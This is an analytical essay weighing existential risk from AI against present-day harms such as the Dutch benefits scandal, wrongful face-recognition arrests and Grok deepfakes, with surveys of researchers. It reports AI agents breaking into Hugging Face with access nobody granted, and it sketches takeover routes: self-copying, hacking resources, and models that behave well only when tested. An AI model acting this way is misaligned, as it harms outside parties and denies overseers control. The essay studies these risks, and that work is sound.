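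The boundary between malicious use and malfunction is also unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cyberattacks under malicious use, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without any person directing them to, which makes the incident a malfunction. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before anyone had identified the attacker, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). A victim has to defend itself the same way in either case, but a regulator needs to know the cause to decide what to require of the developer.

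The case also does not fit neatly into Kasirzadeh's scheme. It was a small disruption of the kind that might accumulate, but it was caused by AI agents acting against their developers' intentions, which is the cause that the decisive hypothesis depends on. Even calling it "present-day harm" stretches the term somewhat, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that no customer had ever used.

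The distinction between harm that people can recover from and harm that they can't still applies. OpenAI found the agents, stopped the tests and locked away the main model. Arguing from this incident to an existential catastrophe requires assuming that future agents could do much greater damage, that they would hide better or resist being shut down, and that no later safeguard would work. The incident makes the first two assumptions somewhat more plausible but provides little evidence about the third. It is strong evidence that AI agents can cause unauthorised harm, but doesn't establish much about how severe that harm could become.

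## The case for putting existential risk first

Nobody has to prove that AI will destroy humanity in order to argue that governments should deal with that danger first. The Hugging Face break-in left open how severe such incidents could become, and advocates of existential priority think this uncertainty is reason enough to act. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If AI wiped out humanity or escaped its control for good, the loss would be total or irreversible.
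2. The probability of such a loss is not negligible.
3. Since nobody could repair the loss afterwards, people must prevent it in advance.
4. People now put too little effort into preventing it.
5. Existential risk from AI therefore deserves priority.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the best-known text in this debate, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The statement includes no argument for this conclusion. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did AI executives and scholars from other fields.

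Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who helped word the statement and collect signatures, gave some of the reasons for it in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article in Time magazine. They expect that future systems may outdo people at persuasion, planning and invention, and that competition will push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to them. If nobody has learnt by then how to make such systems behave as intended, those whose goals conflict with human goals could marginalise people or kill them all. Some critics called the statement an industry ploy. Brauner and Chan reply that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry, which is a good answer about motives but doesn't show how likely extinction is.

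Few people dispute the first premise. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) compares the seven astronauts who died when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 with the eight billion people whom an AI catastrophe could kill. Critics such as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to how advocates use the premise. They argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad can make it outweigh every other problem, however improbable it is. But the premise doesn't require extinction to be infinitely bad, because eight billion deaths are enough to support it, even without counting anyone who might live later.

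### Probabilities that nobody can calculate

The second premise drew wide attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

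In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data supports figures like Hubinger's, and that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, but also that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside AI companies can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People also attach their numbers to different outcomes. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really really badly" (quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*), which need not mean extinction.

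Heidy Khlaaf makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that a scientific claim must be provable or disprovable. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is hard to test, since humanity would survive nine times out of ten even if the figure were right. But researchers can test some of the steps towards extinction, such as whether AI agents hide their actions or whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts the second step. He told Scripps News that the attempt would probably fail, because making a deadly virus requires getting the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right.

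Price replies that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because putting off a decision is also a choice. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that supplied the rocket's seals warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

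However, the engineers had designed the equipment they predicted would fail, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. Price calls this a difference of degree, but it is a large one. Managers knew from the engineers' warning about the seals which launch to delay and why, whereas governments given a guess of 10 per cent have a reason for caution but don't know which system to stop or for how long.

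Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero. More evidence could narrow such gaps if people disagree mainly about how the world works. To test whether they do, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. When optimists and pessimists about existential risk contradicted each other, about two-thirds of their underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11 per cent concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep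 pace and whether people could recover from a failure.

This is encouraging, but the study compared people who think the risk is high with people who think it is low. Two officials who agree on how high the risk is may still disagree over whether to spend money on reducing it or on helping people AI has already harmed, and that disagreement could well be about values.

### What surveys of researchers measured

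Advocates and sceptics both cite surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has repeatedly asked authors at major AI conferences to estimate probabilities. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most. Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* how she and her colleagues coded 3,718 answers by hand. Field asked experts whether they agreed with common arguments about AI safety. The most recent poll, by the news site Cybernews, ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

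| Survey | Respondents | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Chance that the outcome of AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 48% gave at least a 10% chance |
| UCL, 2024 | 3,718 | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk; 10.6% named malicious use |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
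| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% found it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible |

The 2022 figures come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, published by the campaign site If Anyone Builds It. The UCL result also has enthusiastic supporters. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), on the blog Intelligibberish, links it to Elizabeth Gibney's Nature article of 21 April 2026, "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?", and concludes that public debate is badly miscalibrated.

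Its title misstates what the survey found. UCL asked researchers for their greatest worry, so someone who saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction but worried more about criminals would not appear in the 3.4 per cent who named existential risk. The team counted fears about alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately. No worry came close to a majority, and the most common, malicious use, came up only about three times as often as existential risk. Many researchers consider extinction possible but few worry about it most, so the AI Impacts and UCL results are compatible.

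The samples have weaknesses too. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* that its larger 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and a 15 per cent response rate, compared with 4 per cent for UCL's. AI Impacts is a rival surveyor, but it is right that a low response rate makes it harder to know whether respondents are typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected an alarmist bias in AI Impacts' own work, and that the group received some of its money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously.

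Wording matters even within one survey. In the 2023 edition, the median researcher gave AI a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group of respondents considered the same outcome if it came about specifically because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A particular route to extinction cannot be more likely than extinction by any route, so many respondents probably gave rough impressions instead of calculated probabilities. A later survey, from December 2024, found a middle estimate of 10 per cent, but a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

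Field's survey comes closest to explaining the disagreement. He found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think catastrophic risks are overstated and developers can always switch off a misbehaving system. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried respondents also knew least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

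Field suggests that explaining such concepts would help, but the worry may come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came through a Cambridge fellowship programme with which he was affiliated. His respondents' views on priority are more useful here. Although 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42 per cent thought AI that beats humans at science was too distant to be worth worrying about.

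Only the Cybernews poll came after the events of summer 2026, and it was small. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in what appears to be the same poll favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But nearly half expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, and most thought the main dangers came from how people use AI. A "major risk to humanity" can also fall well short of extinction.

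### How low the bar should be

Price doesn't think such uncertainty justifies ignoring the danger. His rule, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight, and he suggests people should accept no higher risk from AI when the whole species is at stake. Anyone who sets the issue aside must then be almost certain that no catastrophe will happen. Price thinks Nature's editors had no basis for such certainty in 2023, when they dismissed warnings about extinction as fearmongering.

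The aviation figure is of limited help because it measures risk per flight, and AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The rule itself is sensible, and hospitals follow it when they examine many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy.

Richards and colleagues worry that this argument would justify extreme actions. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation is too terrible to risk. They argue that just as someone who fully accepted the wager would become a monk, someone who accepted the AI version should want to stop all AI research or even bomb data centres. They add that a large asteroid could end humanity, yet governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because an impact is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

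Price replies that this objection applies to tiny probabilities, and that researchers' estimates for an AI disaster are much higher. The asteroid comparison supports him to some extent. Craters and the orbits of known objects give scientists good evidence that a large asteroid is unlikely to hit the Earth soon, but nobody has comparable evidence that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. However, Price's reply depends on the second premise, and it would be much weaker if the 10 per cent estimates reflected little more than ignorance.

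His rule also applies to the proposed remedies. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy data centres by air strike in countries that violate limits on computing power. Bombing a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, and a person who follows "big bang, low bar" has to take that risk seriously too. Extreme stakes can justify careful preparation for an AI disaster without justifying every measure against it.

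### Opportunities to intervene

Pilots and surgeons have checklists because their predecessors made mistakes. Price argues that people can't learn about a new and catastrophic risk in this way, which supports the third premise. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues agree in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly if superintelligent AI threatened its existence.

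Critics answer that people would have many chances to act before that point. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, said of an all-powerful doomsday computer, "don't build one." Richards and colleagues point out that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and cables. An AI that killed its suppliers would soon stop working unless robots had taken over everything from mining to power plants, which would take a long time. An AI could also kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments can refuse to give it that control.

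Swoboda and colleagues divide these opportunities into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They place little hope in the later ones. By definition, such a system would greatly exceed people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets, hack its way to resources and leave copies of itself on other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. The earlier opportunity, deciding not to build it, is more promising, but only if people recognise the danger in time and cooperate. Researchers have found it hard to predict what new models will be able to do. And when the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, not one leading AI company joined. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the institute.)

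Their case against the later opportunities relies too much on the definition. A system that can outwit everyone will be hard to stop, but developers may first build many systems that can outwit people only in some respects, and learn from controlling those. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, develop this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They argue that a company would not put a system in charge of something important until it had performed reliably in less important work. They would protect society mainly by making it resilient, with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

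This is the best objection to the third premise, because it explains where the time for trial and error would come from. It is weakest in assuming that an AI system will have only the power people give it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had granted them, and a system that behaved well only during testing could pass every trial and then be given more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve. They may be right, but somebody has to solve it before AI systems are given that work, so their view still requires some prevention.

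By September 2026, some AI company leaders wanted to act as early as possible. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing down, and that Amodei then published an essay calling for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also proposed coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Sceptics suspect other motives. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that extinction stories help the companies recruit certain people.

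Whatever Amodei's motives, his proposal shows that people can use an opportunity to intervene only if they agree in advance on what would trigger a halt and who could enforce it. So although the argument from intervention points is a good reason not to despair, it does little to justify waiting.

### Whether the problem needs more effort

Brauner and Chan support the fourth premise when they urge companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and studying its effects on society. They also want much more public money for researchers outside industry, because companies may cut their safety budgets when markets change. They give no figures for current spending. Even if companies do neglect safety compared with new capabilities, existential risk may not be more neglected than, say, help for people whom welfare software has wrongly accused of fraud.

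Some critics think existential risk, including the risk of an AI takeover, needs hardly any effort of its own. Swoboda and colleagues call their reasoning the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice, that society already has good reasons to limit those failings, and that doing so would reduce the existential risk as well.

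They reply that this argument is either false or uninformative. Several research groups might each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results, and then no individual failing caused the danger. If a defender counts the failure to foresee the combination as a human failing, then every technological disaster comes from human failings, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. To find out which failings matter most, people may also have to study takeover scenarios, which the argument was supposed to show is unnecessary.

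This shows that some specialised research is worthwhile, but not how much to do. Brauner and Chan themselves stress that present and future harms share causes. They mention a health system that used past spending as a measure of need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. Its designers failed to specify what they wanted, and the basic worry about superintelligent AI is that its designers will fail in the same way. If the causes overlap this much, work on present harms already reduces existential risk to some degree, and the case for making that risk a separate first priority is weaker.

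### A priority or the first priority

The 2023 statement called extinction risk "a global priority" alongside others and did not rank it first, even among risks from AI. Price wants the same people to handle short-term and long-term risks together. Richards and colleagues deny that extinction risk from AI is a global priority at all, because they take the phrase to mean one of society's highest priorities, on a par with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers have limited time. But Richards and colleagues also support some research into extinction risk from AI, so the practical disagreement is about how much.

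Advocates of putting existential risk first would have to show how much good the next euro or hour spent on it would do. A 10 per cent risk that nobody knew how to reduce would not by itself justify spending anything. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, but it assumes that they could achieve such a reduction. If a government spends €10 million on safety research and lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, it saves about 8,300 lives in expectation, at roughly €1,200 each, which would be extremely good value. If the same spending lowers the probability by one in a billion, each life costs about €1.2 million,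 and other programmes may well do more good. No survey has measured which figure is closer to the truth.

The four premises therefore support making existential risk a priority, with people whose job is to study it and plans for stopping a dangerous project, but they don't support putting it ahead of everything else. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reached a similar position in an analysis written after the 2025 Paris AI summit. It recommended that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, but insisted that policymakers must understand the existential threat as AI approaches human abilities. The break-ins of 2026 are a reason to devote more effort to that threat than Brookings had in mind, though we can't tell from them how much more.

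## The case for putting present-day harm first

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is probably Europe's best-documented case of harm that government software helped to cause. The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 per cent for the poorest. From 2011 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, pursued fraud so harshly that a missing signature on a childcare contract could force a family to repay everything it had received. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, demanded the money back in one payment and often refused to tell them what they had done wrong. Some lost their homes or their marriages. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

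Chermaine Leysner was a student with three children under six when the authority billed her more than €100,000. The dispute lasted nine years, according to a Politico report archived by the AI Incident Database.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). The recognised parents received about €40,400 on average. The government told the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), that it had paid more than €1.7 billion, and that about 60 per cent of recognised parents had received the €30,000 minimum.

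These official figures are not exact. Officials recognised about 14,740 of the parents, a third of the total, only after a fuller review, because they had not qualified at a first check. Some payments may also have been too high. After press reports of overcompensation, the responsible junior minister conceded in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that parliament was right to ask questions.

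### What the software did

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the tax authority's algorithm a small but important part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which people often cite as a case of harm by AI. In 2013 the authority adopted a "risk classification model", a program that scored benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate and adjusted itself with experience. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. A high score suspended the payments and sent the file to an official, who couldn't see why the score was high.

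Other automatic steps involved no machine learning. If officials had labelled somebody a fraudster and she had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and she could no longer pay in instalments. An official had written this rule in terms any reader could understand. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to seize funds whether or not the accusations were true. Machine learning cannot explain Leysner's bill, which came in 2012, before the model existed.

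The 43,753 recognised parents are therefore victims of a harsh policy that software helped to carry out, and only some of them can be victims of machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, another standard example, used no machine learning. It divided people's annual income evenly across fortnights, even when their earnings varied, and sent unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

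The distinction matters when a government chooses a remedy. A minister can read a €3,000 threshold and abolish it. With a learned model, someone usually has to compare different groups' scores, because a model without nationality data may still use postcodes with the same effect. A law that covered only AI would have left most of the Dutch policy's harshness in place.

### Wrongful arrests and fake nudes

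An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests among the existing dangers of AI, along with discrimination in housing and wage theft by software that manages workers. Some of these arrests follow a face-recognition search, which uses machine learning. The software converts a face from a security camera into numbers and looks for similar faces in a database. Suppose the database holds 10 million photographs, and the software wrongly matches one innocent face in 100,000. A search will then produce about 100 innocent lookalikes, whether or not the culprit is in the database. If police put one of them in a line-up, a witness may well pick him, because the software selected him for his resemblance to the culprit.

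In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches, after software matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurred image. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face-recognition match alone. New York police made a similar mistake in April 2025, when they arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in custody.

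Reporters and lawyers have documented only about a dozen such arrests in the US. Police don't always disclose that they used the software, so there may be more. In both cases officers also ignored evidence that should have cleared the suspect, so these were failures of policing as well as of software.

Generative AI can harm people much faster. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and some children so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. British and EU regulators opened investigations that January, and the EU's ban on systems that make such images starts in December 2026.

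### From the cases to a priority

People who want policy to put present-day harm first base their argument on cases like these and the military ones in Gaza. AI in use has already harmed people, and courts or governments have confirmed some of the harm. The victims are identifiable, whoever wronged them owes them a remedy, and remedies exist. They argue that public effort should follow the evidence, so governments should address these harms before speculative ones.

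An influential statement of this view is the reply that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors wrote to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. The four had also written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In the reply, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they say that the letter addresses none of the harms already under way. They name worker exploitation, data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They want companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and be legally accountable for their products' output. They also want the people AI already affects to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

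The reply is too hard on the pause letter, which also asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda and called for liability for harm caused by AI. Both texts also recommend marking synthetic media. But the letter's main demand was a pause on systems more powerful than any then in use, which would not have helped a migrant at an automated border. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who wrote the reply, is quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

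Three months later, the journal Nature took the same side in an editorial headlined "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial in order to criticise it.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give the argument more philosophical support in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but reject longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of an action should dominate decisions. Like Richards and colleagues, they object that extinction then outweighs everything else. Their reason is that the number of future people is almost unlimited, so a parent's right not to face discrimination would count for practically nothing. They also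 share Shendruk's complaint that the probabilities in these calculations only look scientific.

This objection is strong against longtermism but much weaker against the version of existential priority that counts only the eight billion people now alive, because extinction would violate all of their rights too. Loi and colleagues also describe how present harm could lead to disaster if human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and governments therefore can't handle an existential threat. They call this about as plausible as misaligned AI causing a collapse. They suspect a bias against such complicated routes, but acknowledge that this suspicion needs empirical research.

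### How far the premises reach

The argument's strongest premise is that present harms are established, but a list of failures doesn't show that a technology does more harm than good. In *Death by AI*, the psychologist Bloom argues that people should compare AI with the alternatives. After a robot taxi killed a cat in San Francisco, he says, the useful question is how often human drivers do the same. Similarly, a city deciding whether to ban face recognition should compare its errors with those of eyewitnesses, whose mistakes sent innocent people to prison long before police had the software. Even if face recognition made fewer errors, Robert Williams would still be owed compensation, just as a driver with an excellent record still has to compensate a pedestrian he hits.

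That debt limits what the second premise can support. The Dutch state owes its victims compensation because it wronged them, but it doesn't follow that a laboratory in California, or a ministry that had no part in the scandal, should work on welfare software before anything else. The duty to repair a wrong falls mainly on whoever committed it and is much less widely shared than the duty to prevent future harm.

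Remedies exist, but they are incomplete. The Dutch authorities had finished nearly all their main reviews by the end of 2025, seven years after the scandal became public, but still had about 8,700 objections to resolve. Amnesty International complained in 2021 that the fixed payment included no effective redress for discrimination. Money also can't give families back the years they spent in debt. But governments know roughly how to prevent a repetition. They can remove nationality from the scoring, and give reasons and allow appeals before they stop payments. Nobody can give instructions that specific for preventing a takeover by superintelligent AI. This is a good reason to expect the next euro to achieve more if spent on present harm, at least where governments haven't yet taken the obvious precautions.

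The last premise, that effort should follow the evidence, is the least clear. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* urges people who want to anticipate harm to start by working out which harms are most likely. This is sensible advice for choosing between harms of similar size, but it doesn't settle a choice between a near-certain harm to thousands and an unlikely harm to billions, as the comparison of Systems A and B showed. Strong evidence that a harm exists also doesn't show that spending will reduce it.

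It is also unclear whether existential risk gets more money overall than present-day harm. Loi and colleagues object that those who prioritise existential risk receive "outsized resources", and cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. The Dutch government has paid more than five times as much to the victims of one scandal. But compensation does not prevent further harm, so a fair comparison would need figures for preventive work on both sides.

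### Whether companies profit from the fear of extinction

Some critics also accuse AI companies of promoting fear of existential risk because it serves their interests. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wrote in Undark in 2023 that it costs companies much less to call attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with bias, surveillance and lost jobs. He also wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Griffin, in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?*, also calls panic a marketing tactic, one that companies can follow with requests for money and looser rules.

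On the political right, David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of wanting more regulation. According to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, he means that established firms frighten politicians into rules that keep competitors out. A company could want both loose rules on discrimination and strict licences for its rivals, but anyone who accuses it of self-interest should specify which rules it wants.

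Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, gives the fullest version of this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He contrasts AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives decided in December 1953 to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk up future risk to make current risk look small, and present themselves as the only people who can control what they have built. He points out that executives who signed the 2023 pause letter did not pause.

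Good evidence for this would be a memo showing that AI executives thought the risk of extinction was absurd but planned to talk about it to delay rules on discrimination. Lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release comparable internal documents, which showed that executives had privately accepted much of the science they disputed in public. It would be weaker evidence if an AI company consistently supported rules about distant dangers while fighting rules about present ones, or if it routinely dropped its warnings as soon as politicians acted on them.

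Kayser-Bril has no such memo. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret. Two of his supporting facts are questionable. He says that US government documents from around 2016 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but the White House's main AI report of that year does mention human extinction, though only to advise that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy. He also says the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months after she repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, but the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties in November 2025, more than two years after her warning.

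The accusation has more support in the lobbying record. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the statement on extinction. That month he also warned that his company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. A company might act this way because it prefers to discuss distant dangers, or because it sincerely fears extinction and also wants to avoid the burden of compliance.

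Brauner and Chan point out that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics outside industry, which counts against the accusation. DAIR had anticipated this kind of reply when it called the academics enjoying AI's boom "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", but it gave no figures. Industry money does reach many university departments, but it also reaches critics of prioritising existential risk. Mitchell, for instance, was working for the AI company Hugging Face when she criticised the pause letter. Calo, who makes the accusation, thinks most signatories are sincere.

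Warnings can also cost companies money. After Anthropic researchers issued warnings in September 2026, the newsletter Big Technology observed that politicians were calling for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. It concluded that the warnings, if they were marketing, were a "massive failure". This argument is persuasive about 2026 and about employees who speak without permission, but less so about 2023, when executives could reasonably expect a warning to bring them influence at little cost. Big Technology also notes that whistleblowers can gain from their warnings through book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

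The warning could be true even if its motive were proven selfish. A locksmith profits from the fear of burglary, but people can check burglary rates without asking him. People should give a seller's warning less weight and look for independent evidence. Such evidence is harder to find for extinction risk, because much of the case depends on expert judgement, and the experts with the best access to new models often work for the companies. Motive therefore deserves more attention here than it would if anyone could check the claims, and it is a reason to fund independent research and let outsiders examine the models.

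Part of the complaint holds even if everyone is sincere. An essay in Prospect argues that technology companies have set the terms of the debate, and that their leaders now seem to believe their own myth. In it, Bender objects that journalists treat industry insiders as the experts, whether they praise AI or fear it, and confine critics to the role of sceptic. An engineer who trains language models may know a lot about how they fail in tests, but that doesn't make her an authority on how a benefits office will use them.

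### When documented victims come too late

The most serious objection to putting present-day harm first is that governments that act only on documented harm will act too late to prevent irreversible harm. Price and Connelly raise this objection against Nature's editorial, using a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A criminal court accepts some mistaken acquittals to avoid convicting innocent people. They argue that an existential threat calls for the approach of a hospital, which tests many healthy patients to avoid missing a warning sign.

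The Dutch benefits scandal supports acting on warnings before harm is fully documented, which should trouble advocates of putting present-day harm first. In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The officials responsible took years to accept how bad things were. Waiting for a full record of victims was a poor policy even though money could partly repair the harm.

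Advocates can answer that failed tests, near misses and incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face count as evidence, even without victims. If so, following the evidence already justifies some work on loss of control, and will justify more if such incidents accumulate. Many of the people who made the case in 2023 held views compatible with this. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden, cited a working group which held that present-day harms and uncertain future risks both needed urgent attention.

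Loi and colleagues also reply that governing today's systems well would "leave behind institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". A regulator that can demand a company's records, inspect its software and stop a sale has powers it would also need against a dangerous model. This is their best reply, because those powers are hard to create in an emergency. But powers alone won't be enough. An auditor who has spent her career comparing how often migrants and citizens are wrongly flagged for fraud will not know how to test whether a model conceals its abilities, or when to stop its training. The regulator would have to hire people who do and let them act before anyone is hurt, which means spending part of its budget on harm that has no victims yet.

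## Whether concern for one crowds out the other

A regulator that spends part of a fixed budget on testing frontier models has less left for checking welfare software. Many people who want policy to put present-day harm first believe that, on a much larger scale, attention to existential risk has similarly reduced attention to present-day harm. A committee of the UK's House of Lords accepted a version of this distraction claim in 2024. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee found fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse images.

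The crowding-out claim can be about what individuals worry about, where public attention and money go, or what legislators put into law, and it may be true of only some of these. Richards and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could work in all three cases: people and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it. They are right about that, but attention to extinction could displace attention to unrelated topics, such as football, rather than to biased algorithms. The claim is also hard to test, because doing so requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction.

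### What five headlines did to people's worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the groups' texts differed more in content than in tone. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

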